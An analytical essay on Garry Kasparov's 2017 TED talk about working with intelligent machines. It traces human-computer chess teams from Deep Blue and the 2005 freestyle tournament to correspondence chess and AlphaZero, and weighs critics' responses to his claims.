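# Garry Kasparov's 2017 TED talk on working with intelligent machines

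## Deep Blue and the first human-computer chess teams

Garry Kasparov became world chess champion in 1985, at the age of 22, and held the title for fifteen years. In April 2017 he gave a talk at the TED conference titled *Don't fear intelligent machines. Work with them*, and his book *Deep Thinking* came out at about the same time. His argument rests largely on chess, where he played first against computers and later with them as partners. The games he drew on took place between 1985 and 2005, and he had already presented the same lesson in a 2010 essay.

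In 1985, months before he became world champion, Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg. He walked from board to board for more than five hours and won every game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled that the score surprised hardly anyone. He got into trouble only once, against a model that the manufacturer Saitek sold under his name, and he escaped by offering a sacrifice that the machine should have refused.

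Eleven years later he faced Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with special chess hardware. It won the opening game of their first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, but Kasparov won the match 4–2 (a win counts one point, a draw half). IBM doubled the machine's processing power for the rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws. Deep Blue won 3½–2½, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under tournament conditions.

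### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue relied on brute-force search. A program of this kind generates every legal move from the current position, every legal reply to each, and so on down to some depth. An evaluation function then scores the position at the end of each line by adding up the value of the pieces and adjusting the total for factors such as king safety and pawn structure. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will always pick the move with the best score for itself, and plays the move that leads to the best result.

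Looking far ahead in chess is difficult because the number of possible lines multiplies so quickly. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead (three moves by each side) means examining 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. At Deep Blue's speed of roughly 200 million positions a second, that takes nine seconds, and one more half-move takes over five minutes. Programs therefore prune their search by dropping a move once they find a single reply that refutes it. In the ideal case, pruning lets a program search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation.

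Searching many moves ahead is of little use if the program scores the resulting positions wrongly, and Deep Blue depended on people to make its scoring accurate. Grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess), chiefly the American Joel Benjamin, helped IBM's engineers prepare the openings and tune the evaluation function, which produced the scores.

In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win two or three pawns and instead played a quiet bishop move that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. He suspected that a person had intervened. He later resigned in a position where, as his friends told him the next morning, he could have forced a draw. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, he told Doggers that he would have tried the drawing line against a human opponent, but assumed the computer could not have overlooked it. He lost half a point because he trusted the machine's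 calculation over his own, a mistake that a player partnered with a computer can make just as easily.

IBM declined a third match and retired Deep Blue. Kasparov thought it was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. In 2003 he drew matches against two commercial programs running on ordinary multiprocessor servers, and he later estimated that champions and computers were truly competitive for about ten years, from 1994 to 2004. Almost all the first experiments with teams of humans and computers took place during that period or just after it, when the best human players and the best machines were still fairly close in strength and made different kinds of mistakes.

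### Advanced Chess at León

After the defeat, Kasparov thought that computers are good at what people do badly, and vice versa, so a player working with a machine might produce better chess than anyone had yet seen. He called the format Advanced Chess and tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. According to Crowther (1998), in *The Week in Chess 188*, the players had identical PCs with the chess engine Fritz 5 and a large database of earlier games. Each had one hour for all his moves, and a screen showed the audience the variations he was checking.

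The match ended 3–3, with two wins each and two draws, and Kasparov then won a play-off of very fast games without computers. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess, also without computers. Kasparov wrote in his essay that the results differed because the computer kept both players from blundering, which cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

That is plausible, but ten games are few, and Crowther's account suggests that some of the lost advantage may have come from Kasparov's poor use of the machine. Kasparov consulted the engine more than Topalov did, which is probably why he ran short of time in the first game. On the second day he waited several minutes for an analysis before realising that the program would never produce a useful one, and then moved on intuition. Late in the fifth game he relied on the engine when he would have done better to play the position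 himself, and he probably missed a draw as a result. He was also lucky in the last game, because Topalov had the better position but allowed a draw by repetition, which he later regretted.

Kasparov came to much the same view. In the essay he blamed the time limit, which gave the players little chance to consult their computers. In the 2017 talk he said more bluntly that he and Topalov had both "failed to combine human and machine skills effectively".

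Others doubted that the format was worth improving. Hartston (1998), in *Chess*, his column in The Independent, called the match "rather pointless", and Crowther expected the format never to be more than an exhibition. It still lasted five years at León, as ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* recounts, though Kasparov fell out with the organisers and did not return. The Indian grandmaster Viswanathan Anand won the next three events. When he beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in 1999, The Independent's columnist had never seen anyone else operate the database nearly as fast. Anand was by then also the stronger player, so the score does not show how much his speed with the database helped.

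### The freestyle tournament of 2005

Freestyle chess dropped the remaining restrictions. Entrants could use any engine or book, consult friends, and play alone, in a team, or by letting a computer run unattended. ChessBase, the German company that sells Fritz, ran an online freestyle event on its own server between May 28 and June 19 and set out the rules in *The $20,000 free-for-all chess tournament* (2005). The prize money came from the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which was also developing Hydra, a chess supercomputer like Deep Blue.

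Untitled players had to start in a qualifier, which drew 48 entrants from twenty countries. ChessBase's *Eleven qualify for main Freestyle tournament* printed their letters, which describe very different approaches. Djafar Baigi of Munich let a four-processor server play by itself under the name Dieb Fritz. Peter Feldtmann guided the opening, rarely intervened after that, and complained that the humans in the event did very little. One team analysed on eight computers, with a man running between them to type in moves, and concluded that two or three would have been enough.

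An entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7. Grandmasters, international masters (the title below grandmaster) and the big machines then joined for an eight-round main event, played at an hour a game plus 15 seconds a move. ZackS won that too, with 6½ points, a point ahead of the field. Neither version of Hydra reached the quarter-finals. The 16-processor machine, which played without human involvement, scored 3½ points out of 8, and the 32-processor machine, which had some human help, scored 4 (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). The 32-processor machine's team had installed its software two days before the start and had not fully tested it.

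Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Dieb Fritz, the only unattended machine left, lost to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was using a weaker computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess-playing entity in the world. Everybody assumed that ZackS included at least one grandmaster, and Kasparov was rumoured to be on the team.

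ZackS beat an international master in the quarter-final and Kosyrev in the semi-final. It then won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a colleague rated above 2600. The team revealed its members' names only after the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen were amateurs from New Hampshire with no titled helper. Cramton, a school soccer coach, had a US rating of 1685. Stephen, a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, was rated 1381 (1398 in that first report). Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower should score about three points in a thousand games.

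The winners used modest equipment, an AMD 3200+ and two Pentium PCs running at 2.8 and 1.6 gigahertz. They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience of such positions or on what the engines agreed on. Each man then investigated different lines. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew from long use how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position, and they watched for the horizon effect, in which an engine stops its search just before a critical move. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server.

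In the decisive third game of the final, the pair used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16 they played a pawn thrust he had found in a correspondence game. By then they had more time on the clock than they had started with, while Dobrov had about 54 minutes left. On move 23 nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but the two amateurs moved their queen because they thought it would force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square before he could advance in the centre. A few moves later Fritz 8 rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but the amateurs won in 58 moves.

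They admitted that they could not handle very complicated positions at this speed. In the quarter-final, they nearly lost one game and argued themselves out of a winning chance in another.

### Kasparov's rule about process

Kasparov expressed the lesson as a formula in his essay, a review of Diego Rasskin-Gutman's book *Chess Metaphors* that the New York Review of Books published in February 2010. He wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. By process he meant how a team divides the work between person and machine and settles their disagreements. He repeated the formula almost word for word in the talk.

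Luck is a poor explanation for ZackS's whole run. Among eight equally strong teams, each would win the knock-out stage one time in eight, and a single decisive game settled the final, but ZackS had also finished a full point ahead in the two earlier stages. The tournament still gives Kasparov's rule limited support, because nobody recorded how the grandmasters' teams worked. He inferred that their process was "inferior" from the fact that they lost, which makes the rule hard to refute. The clearest accounts of people using machines badly come from León and from amateurs in the qualifier. The winners also had unusual opening preparation, three computers, two people and years of experience with engines. Nobody tested these factors separately, and any of them might explain much of the result. A strong machine with a person beside it could also succeed. According to the Chessprogramming wiki,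 Hydra, entered together with its sponsor, won a freestyle event in April 2006.

The tournament showed that two weak players could organise their work with computers well enough to beat grandmasters who also had computers. The result is striking, but one tournament is not enough to estimate how often process outweighs strength, in chess or anywhere else.

### Augmentation and synergy

The claim that people and machines do better together can mean either augmentation or synergy. Augmentation means that a person with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone. If H, M and T are the results of the human, the machine and the team, augmentation is T > H, and synergy is T > max(H, M).

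Eros Riccio, an Italian entrant in the 2005 qualifier, was at work during the opening round, so he told his father, a weak player, to make whatever moves Shredder 9 suggested. His father won, playing far better than he could have alone but adding nothing to the program's own play.

Computers clearly improved Cramton and Stephen's play. The León match is less helpful as evidence than it looks, because both players used a computer in every game, so it never compared an assisted player with an unassisted one.

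The best evidence for synergy is the poor showing of the unattended machines in 2005. People playing alone were already far weaker than the top machines. Two days after the freestyle final, the 32-processor Hydra began a match against Michael Adams, Britain's leading grandmaster, and won 5½–½, according to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005). If machines were well ahead of people, a team that beat strong machines was probably better than either a person or a machine alone. Kosyrev beat Dieb Fritz with a weaker computer, and ZackS finished three points above the unattended Hydra. A clean test would have set the winners against their own three PCs running unattended, but nobody played that match. Still, in 2005 a person seems to have helped even a very strong engine, provided the person knew when to overrule it.

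## What Kasparov argued in 2017 and how reviewers responded

Kasparov made his case publicly several times in spring 2017. He published an essay in the Wall Street Journal on 14 April and gave the TED talk in Vancouver on 24 April. *Deep Thinking*, which he wrote with Mig Greengard, came out on 2 May, and TED released the video of the talk on 30 May. The versions overlap heavily, but the talk as he delivered it leaves out the claim that machines will free people for creative work.

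### The talk

Kasparov began with the 32 computers he beat in 1985. He then compared his later match to the story of John Henry, the "steel-driving man" of African American legend who raced a steam-powered hammer through a mountain (transcript on Amara, a subtitling site). He complained that people still talk about technology as a race or a war in which machines kill off jobs.

Unlike John Henry, who beat a machine but died doing it, Kasparov lost to one and found that the chess world still wanted a human champion. He said that a free phone app now played better than Deep Blue, yet more people played chess than ever, despite doomsayers' predictions that nobody would touch a game machines had conquered. He credited Deep Blue's victory to the four people who built it, comparing himself to Mount Everest and them to climbers who had reached the summit.

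Kasparov spent little time on whether Deep Blue was intelligent and left the definition of intelligence to philosophers. The machine played like a grandmaster, but people learned almost nothing about human thought from its method. He cared more about how people feel when they live and work with machines. Facing Deep Blue in 1996, he could not tell what it was capable of and wondered if it was invincible. He told the audience they might feel the same on their first ride in a driverless car, or when a computer acting as their manager first gives them an order.

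After briefly describing León, the 2005 freestyle tournament and his rule about process, Kasparov concluded that people need better interfaces to coach their machines. Outside chess, he said, people already use online translation to get the gist of a foreign news article. They use their experience to make sense of the rough result, and the machine learns from their corrections. He saw the same arrangement spreading to medical diagnosis, investing and security analysis, where the machine gets 80 or 90 percent of the way and a person decides.

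These examples support partnership less than he suggested. A reader helps the translation program because it makes mistakes, so a better program will need less help. His next example supports partnership even less. He said nobody would send children to school in a self-driving car that was 90 or even 99 percent accurate, so the technology needs "a few more crucial decimal places". That would improve the machine without giving its passengers any part in the driving.

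In the last three minutes, Kasparov said that machines had once replaced farm animals and manual labour and were now threatening to replace "people with college degrees and political influence". He called this excellent news, arguing that every profession must eventually feel this pressure or humanity will have stopped making progress. He said that people cannot choose where progress stops and that "we have to speed up". In his view, machines have calculations, instructions and objectivity, while people have understanding, purpose and passion. He said people should worry about what machines still cannot do, because realising humanity's grandest dreams will require their help. He added that no skill, whether swinging a hammer or playing chess, defines humanity, and ended by saying that only a human can dream.

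Few people responded to the talk itself. According to the TED Blog's *Humans must face our fears* (2017), the curator Chris Anderson followed it with questions about Vladimir Putin, so nobody on stage challenged Kasparov's claims about machines. Axios' *Garry Kasparov: Humans don't have to lose when tech wins* (2017) and the BBC's *Ted 2017* (2017) summarised the talk without criticism. Silver (2017), in *Kasparov at TED*, recommended the video to ChessBase's readers, who left seven comments. One commenter wrote only "Ridiculous", and another objected to one of Kasparov's examples, seeing no major breakthroughs from AI in medicine. The ICGA Journal, which specialises in game-playing programs, reprinted the transcript that year under Kasparov's name.

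### The paragraph about creative work

Kasparov never used the word "creativity" on stage. In *Garry Kasparov at Ted Talks*, published the day TED released the video, Kasparov (2017) explained that he had skipped a paragraph because he was running low on time, and he included it from his rehearsal script. In that paragraph, he said that machines had taken over physical labour and let people develop their minds. He said intelligent machines would continue the process by taking over "the more menial aspects of cognition" and elevating people's lives toward "curiosity, creativity, beauty, and joy".

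The omission was an accident of timing. Kasparov had used almost the same sentence in the Wall Street Journal essay, which Techdirt's *How Garry Kasparov Learned To Stop Worrying & Love The Machines* (2017) quotes, and he used it again in the book. Still, people who know only the video have heard his list of what people have and machines lack, but not his forecast of what people will do all day once machines have taken over much of their work.

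### Five claims

Taken together, the talk, the book and the interviews of 2017 contain five separate claims:

1. People go on valuing human performance after machines have surpassed it.
2. A person with a machine and a good process beats the machine alone.
3. Machines take over menial thinking and free people for creative work.
4. Purpose and the choice of new directions stay human.
5. People should speed up technological progress.

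Claim 5 is a recommendation. The other four are about what is or will be true, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. The delivered talk includes every claim except claim 3.

The reviewers who examined these ideas were writing about Kasparov's book, *Deep Thinking*. Most liked it, especially as chess history. Reviewers found the last third weakest, which Kasparov described on his website as being about "the bright future of our lives with intelligent machines". Collins (2017), in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, thought the history made the book worth reading but called its discussion of human and machine intelligence "relatively thin".

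### Human chess as a guide to other work

For chess, claim 1 was well supported in 2017. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, reviewed the book for Nature in *Demis Hassabis reviews "Deep Thinking"* (Hassabis, 2017). He cited World Chess Federation figures showing that more people played chess than ever before. He added that anyone could now practise for free against software stronger than the greatest masters, so the machines had helped people to play better.

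The implications for other work are much less clear. In *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*, Jonathan Schaeffer (2017), a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, noted that chess is unusual because its rules never change, its board is small, and it involves no chance or hidden information. He was explaining why Deep Blue had little lasting effect on AI research. A difference that matters more for claim 1 is that chess spectators want to see people compete, whereas customers buy most other work for the result.

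The economist Robin Hanson (2017) opened *Grandmasters vs. Gigabytes*, his review for the Wall Street Journal, with a joke that illustrates the same difficulty. He asked whether readers remembered the inspiring tales of the last cashiers and travel agents struggling against the machines, and answered, "Me neither." A reader commenting on Techdirt wrote more bluntly that perhaps a thousand people in the world are chess masters, while automation could displace tens of millions. Public affection for human champions can support a small profession, but it gives employers no reason to keep travel agents.

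Kasparov also used the chess example to make a point that these objections do not address. Adam Thierer, a writer on technology policy, quoted him in Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2017) as saying that players who quickly mastered computers and databases thrived, while most of the few who failed to do so slid down the rating lists. This is good advice for people in a profession that survives, but it does not help them predict whether theirs will.

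### Whether the human partner keeps a role

Five days after the talk, the economist Tyler Cowen questioned Kasparov about claim 2 on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017). Cowen asked whether a person with a set of programs was still better than the single strongest chess program. "There's no doubt about it," Kasparov replied. Cowen then asked about a stronger opponent, Rybka Cluster, a chess engine running on many computers at once. Kasparov thought the team would still win, but said it depended on the operator, and he ruled himself out as "not a very good operator". He concluded that he "would probably bet on the human plus machine".

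Within a few exchanges, Kasparov had weakened his claim from certain to probable. To support it, he repeated the rule he had drawn from the 2005 tournament and mentioned no later result. He also acknowledged that people playing alone had fallen far behind computers. He put world champion Magnus Carlsen's chances of winning even one of ten games against a computer below 50 percent, even with no penalty for losing the rest. So the human partner in a 2017 team would have had to contribute something other than better chess, such as knowing when a disagreement between two engines matters.

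In another interview that year, *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, he told Mols that some people called his rule about process "Kasparov's Law" and that he was sure it held "in all fields of human-machine cooperation", not only in chess. He said hospital patients would trust a doctor who knew how to use the machine, and experts would become operators, like a pilot with an autopilot. He also said translation programs might reach 95 percent accuracy but never 100, and "this is where humans can make the difference".

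That conclusion does not follow, because a person who corrects a machine's mistakes can also overrule its correct answers. Suppose the machine alone is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person fixes a share *r* of its mistakes but wrongly overrules a share *s* of its correct answers. The team is more accurate than the machine alone only if (1 − *a*)*r* > *as*. If the machine is right 80 percent of the time and the person fixes half its mistakes, the person helps as long as they overrule fewer than 12.5 percent of its correct answers. At 99 percent accuracy, the limit falls to about 0.5 percent, so people need much better judgment to improve on the machine, even though it still makes mistakes.

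Kasparov seems to have accepted something like this in the book. Collins reports that Kasparov expected algorithms and hardware to improve until the human partner added nothing. Collins concluded that the hope of a lasting partnership was "short-lived" and that his own view was not very different. This passage is hard to reconcile with a law for all fields. The rule about process could still hold if the best process were eventually to leave the machine alone, but claim 2 would then be false. The most charitable reading is that Kasparov meant claim 2 to hold in each field for some unspecified period. His publisher, Hachette, promised synergy with no time limit in its description of *Deep Thinking*, where the partnership produces results "better than either can achieve alone".

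### Menial and creative thinking

Claim 3 depends on a boundary between the thinking that machines take over and the thinking that people still do. The book's subtitle, *Where Machine Intelligence Ends and Human Creativity Begins*, attributes creativity to humans. According to Hassabis, the title refers to Kasparov's belief that chess engines can calculate but cannot innovate or create.

Hassabis then described a program that appeared to do both. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the time. Several of its moves had never appeared in human games. Move 37 of the second game was an early play on the fifth line, which went against centuries of accepted Go wisdom. Hassabis did not offer this as an objection, and he had an obvious interest in praising his company's work, but the move is a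 good counterexample to the claim that machines can only follow strategies people have given them.

Kasparov himself largely gave up the distinction between menial and creative work. When Mols asked whether machines could be creative, he said that "the result is everything" and that in this sense they could. On Conversations with Tyler, he predicted that machines would eventually do better at "everything that we know how to do". If so, "menial" just means whatever machines have already learned to do, and a creative task is safe only until they learn it too. A philosopher writing in Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023) made a similar criticism.

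Hanson quoted the sentence about menial cognition and creativity as one of the book's assertions with "not much analysis" behind it. Kasparov (2017) gave somewhat more analysis in his Wall Street Journal essay, where he argued that many jobs, such as drone pilot and genetic counsellor, had not existed twenty years earlier. He also argued that workers who lost their jobs to robots would find it easier to start again because smarter tools need less training. A child with an iPad, he argued, could do in minutes what had taken time and knowledge on a PC a decade before.

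This is a reasonable argument that new jobs will appear, but it does not show that they will be creative or that the people who lost the old ones will get them. Kasparov acknowledged part of this problem in the essay, admitting that telling redundant workers to retrain is much easier than being one of them and asking how soon the new training would also become worthless. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen suggested that schools might take thirty or forty years to adapt while AI moved much faster, and asked whether some people would be left behind. "Yes and no," Kasparov said. He wanted schools to teach children how to learn and "some sort of safety cushions" for older workers, but he did not say what the cushions should be. Even Thierer, who admired the book, expected critics to want a more precise plan.

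### Who chooses the goals

Once machines can be creative, much of the optimism depends on claim 4. Kasparov told Mols that people would still be needed to explore the deep sea and deep space, where they must make decisions without data. He made the claim most strongly that September in his Fortune article, *Garry Kasparov: There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine* (Kasparov, 2017), where he wrote that people must keep thinking up new directions for AI to explore, and that this is "a job that can never be done by a machine".

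He did not explain why machines could "never" choose what to explore next, and the rest of the essay makes that claim harder to accept. A few paragraphs earlier, he had written that machines have "limitless potential", figure out rules people do not know how to teach them, and even teach themselves better ways to learn.

Hanson's main criticism applies here. He thought Kasparov wrote knowledgeably about the computers that had beaten him but over-generalised from them to "all computers everywhere and forever". Kasparov writes in the book that machines cannot dream, "not even in sleep mode". Hanson replied that this is true today, but that no one can say how far computers might improve. He made the same objection to Kasparov's remarks that computers do not understand general concepts or know how to bluff. The criticism is fair, because engineers built Deep Blue to do one thing, and its lack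 of purpose may not extend to other machines.

Schaeffer gave some better evidence for the human side, at least as of 2017. Kasparov had retired from chess, chosen a new career in politics, trained himself for it and carried out his plans at great personal risk. Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo could do anything like this. The example shows a large gap between a person and two game-playing programs, though not that the gap is permanent.

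Kasparov could have defended a weaker version of his claim, that people *should* decide what machines are for, whatever machines become able to do. Hanson's objection does not apply to that version, which is about who ought to be in charge, not what machines will be able to do. But on that version, people keep the role only if they choose to, and they could lose it by handing over one decision after another.

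Kasparov's praise of passion also fits awkwardly with his own 1997 match in New York. Passion may well give people a reason to play chess at all, but it also helped Kasparov to lose that match. Nicholas Carr reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, and *The master and the machine*, an extract on his blog Rough Type, deals with the second game. Kasparov was used to reading his opponents' minds, and the machine had no mind to read. Carr thought its blankness created doubt in Kasparov and became one of its greatest advantages, so that it won as much through psychology as through skill.

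### The case for speeding up

Near the end of the book, Kasparov wrote that people must not try to slow machines down, "because that slows us down as well". Hanson tended to agree with such claims but found them "more preached than argued". The writings of 2017 do contain two scattered arguments, one much better than the other.

The weaker argument is that resisting machine intelligence is futile. In passages that Thierer quotes, Kasparov compared opposing it to "lobbying against electricity or rockets", and he thought that if one country clamped down on innovation, others would welcome it. He may be right, but an argument that nobody can control the pace of progress is a poor basis for telling people to increase it, since anyone who can speed it up can presumably also slow it down. His remark about other countries is more useful because it explains why one country might lose by holding back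 alone, though it does not count against several countries slowing down together.

Kasparov's better argument, made in the Wall Street Journal essay, was that people whose jobs are at risk from the current wave of technology depend on the next wave for the growth that creates new ones. A society that stopped halfway would suffer the job losses without getting that growth. He was assuming that the next wave would create more work than it destroyed, as he believed earlier waves had. Thierer added evidence from a report by Robert Atkinson and John Wu, who found that disruption in the American labour market was at its lowest since the Civil War. That was a good reason not to panic in 2017, though the finding covered only the effects of machines already in use.

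Kasparov also thought that people's fears would pass. On Conversations with Tyler he recalled that people once refused to trust elevators without operators, until a strike in New York left them climbing the stairs. The comparison works better for passengers nervous about driverless cars than for elevator operators, who were right to fear losing their jobs.

The blog Afflictor complained that Kasparov gave "short shrift" to the potential pitfalls of intelligent machines. He did acknowledge some. He welcomed the work of privacy advocates, and in an interview that he excerpted on his page for *Deep Thinking*, he warned that people who were fearful and failed to press ahead could be "overwhelmed by automation and inequality". He treated this mainly as a reason for ambition, and called optimism "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

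He also expected AI to arrive gradually. He told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he was "not as optimistic about its development" as others, and that it was not moving at the threatening speed doomsayers predicted. He called for faster progress while he thought progress was fairly slow, and he did not say whether he would give the same advice if it turned out to be fast.

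## Chess after 2017 and what people still add

The freestyle results closest in time to Kasparov's talk favoured the human partner less than those of 2005 had. In 2014 InfinityChess, an online chess server, invited 30 experienced entrants to play 29 rounds, at 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round they could decide whether to steer their engines by hand or let them play unattended. Anson Williams of England and a team of helpers won with 20½ points, one point ahead of second place, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

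In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, tournament director Arno Nickel (2014) reported that after 18 rounds the teams had won 24 games against unattended engines, lost 13 and drawn 59, a lead of 53½–42½. The teams had White, and so the advantage of the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. Had they kept their scoring rate with each color but played White in only half the games, they would have taken about 54 percent of the points. Two equal sides would split 37 decisive games at least as unevenly as 24–13 about one time in ten.

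The teams' lead also depended on which engine they faced. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on very powerful machines and finished level with the teams, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. The teams gained their whole lead in the other 66 games, mostly against the open-source engine Stockfish. In 2014, a person probably still improved on an ordinary engine, but there was no sign of an improvement on the best-equipped one.

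One game from the tournament shows how a person could help, and how easily they could fail to. Erdogan Günes, playing Black with several engines, could have won with a queen check on move 34. His engines rated the check as no better than a draw, so he traded queens into a level ending. His opponent was using a different engine, Komodo, and had noticed how strong the check was. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three minutes. But once somebody entered the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea in half a minute.

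Tyler Cowen had written that human-computer teams were losing their edge before he questioned Kasparov about them, as Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big* reported. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026), an unsigned compilation whose title uses a common nickname for such teams, puts the turning point in 2017, when an engine called Zor, playing without human help, won InfinityChess's Ultimate Challenge and the best team came third. The compilation gives no scores, and a single tournament is weak evidence against Kasparov's rule, just as the 2005 event was weak evidence for it.

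### How help turns into harm

The risk of overruling correct answers, which weakened Kasparov's argument about translation programs, applies to chess engines too. Suppose the engine alone errs on a share *e* of its moves, and the person corrects a share *c* of those errors but spoils a share *w* of the good moves. The team then errs on this share of moves:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

As an illustration, a person might correct 30 percent of a chess engine's errors and spoil 2 percent of its good moves. If the engine errs on 10 percent of moves, the team errs on 8.8 percent, so the person helps. If the engine errs on 1 percent, the team errs on 2.68 percent, so the person nearly triples the error rate. The person does more harm than good once the engine's error rate falls below 6.25 percent.

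Chess engines have improved enormously, and faster hardware is only part of the reason. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) ran a modern version of Stockfish on a 200-megahertz Pentium Pro, a chip released in 1995. He estimated its rating at about 3300, compared with just under 2800 for Kasparov at the time. A player rated 500 points lower than an opponent should score about five points in a hundred games. In 2025 an engine tuned to play without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2 in very fast online games, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). Few people can expect to spot mistakes made by engines this strong.

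People also spoil moves, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with chess judgment. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists games from the 2014 event in which entrants typed in the wrong move. One moved a knight to a square where he had meant to push a pawn. Another, short of time, thought he had blundered and resigned a position that was only slightly worse. The analysis excludes these games when measuring performance, much as engine testers discard games in which a program crashed. This overstates the teams' performance, because an unattended engine does not make such mistakes.

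Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, found a pattern in the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 that fits this account. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4 to judge 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by computers alone. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same move as Stockfish 4, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for the smallest average error. Perhaps the teams usually found the best move but made larger errors when they missed it, though Regan's measures cannot show whether the person or the engine caused those errors.

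### Correspondence chess

If people still improve on engines anywhere, it is most likely in correspondence chess. Players have days to think about a move, so they don't have to rush when two engines disagree. The world championship final that ended in 2022 allowed engines and gave players 50 days for every ten moves.

Decisive games almost disappeared from these finals during the decades when engines became strong. The figures below come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), except those for the latest final, which come from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, written for the game's international federation.

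| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 132 | 49 | 37.1% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 35.8% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

Even the last two rows overstate how often somebody won by playing better. *32nd ICCF WC Statistics* shows that one competitor lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. Only four of the 120 games between the other players had a winner. All ten wins in the 33rd final came about because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. Ten people who had drawn all their other games share the title. By August 2026 the players in the 34th final had finished 54 percent of their games, "unfortunately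 all in draws!", as Tani (2026) wrote in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he calls it a fantasy that anyone could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. He thinks the games are drawn because the grandmasters have all learned to work with engines and put in huge amounts of time. He describes a piece sacrifice that the computer evaluated correctly only after he had made it analyse the consequences. *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* reproduces a 119-move game from the final in which Edwards spent 38 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing one pawn by one square. He believes no computer would have found the plan.

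He may be right about the plan, but the game was still a draw. Draws like this make correspondence chess hard to use as a test today. Once neither side makes a losing mistake, better moves no longer change the score, so the standings would be the same whether a person added a little or nothing. The obvious experiment is to enter an unattended engine on good hardware in a final and see whether it loses. If it drew every game, Edwards's months of work would have improved his analysis but not his results.

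No recent result shows a person improving on the best engine. The last reasonable evidence of synergy in chess is Nickel's count from 2014, and it was weak even then. Kasparov was probably out of date when he told Cowen in 2017 that he would bet on the human-machine team.

### AlphaZero and Kasparov's reply

In December 2017, seven months after *Deep Thinking* came out, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games or advice. It started with the rules and random moves, and within 24 hours it was playing better than any human.

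It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result. A search then explores the more promising moves and arrives at a better set of move probabilities than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself this way. After each batch, training adjusts the network to make the following quantity smaller (leaving out a term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large):

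(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

Here *z* is the actual result of the game, *v* is the predicted result, *π* is the set of move probabilities from the search, and *p* is the set from the network. The first part improves the predictions of who will win. The second part brings the network's first guess closer to the choice it would reach after searching. The next search then starts from a better guess and reaches a better choice, and this repeats over millions of games.

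AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it did not win by brute force.

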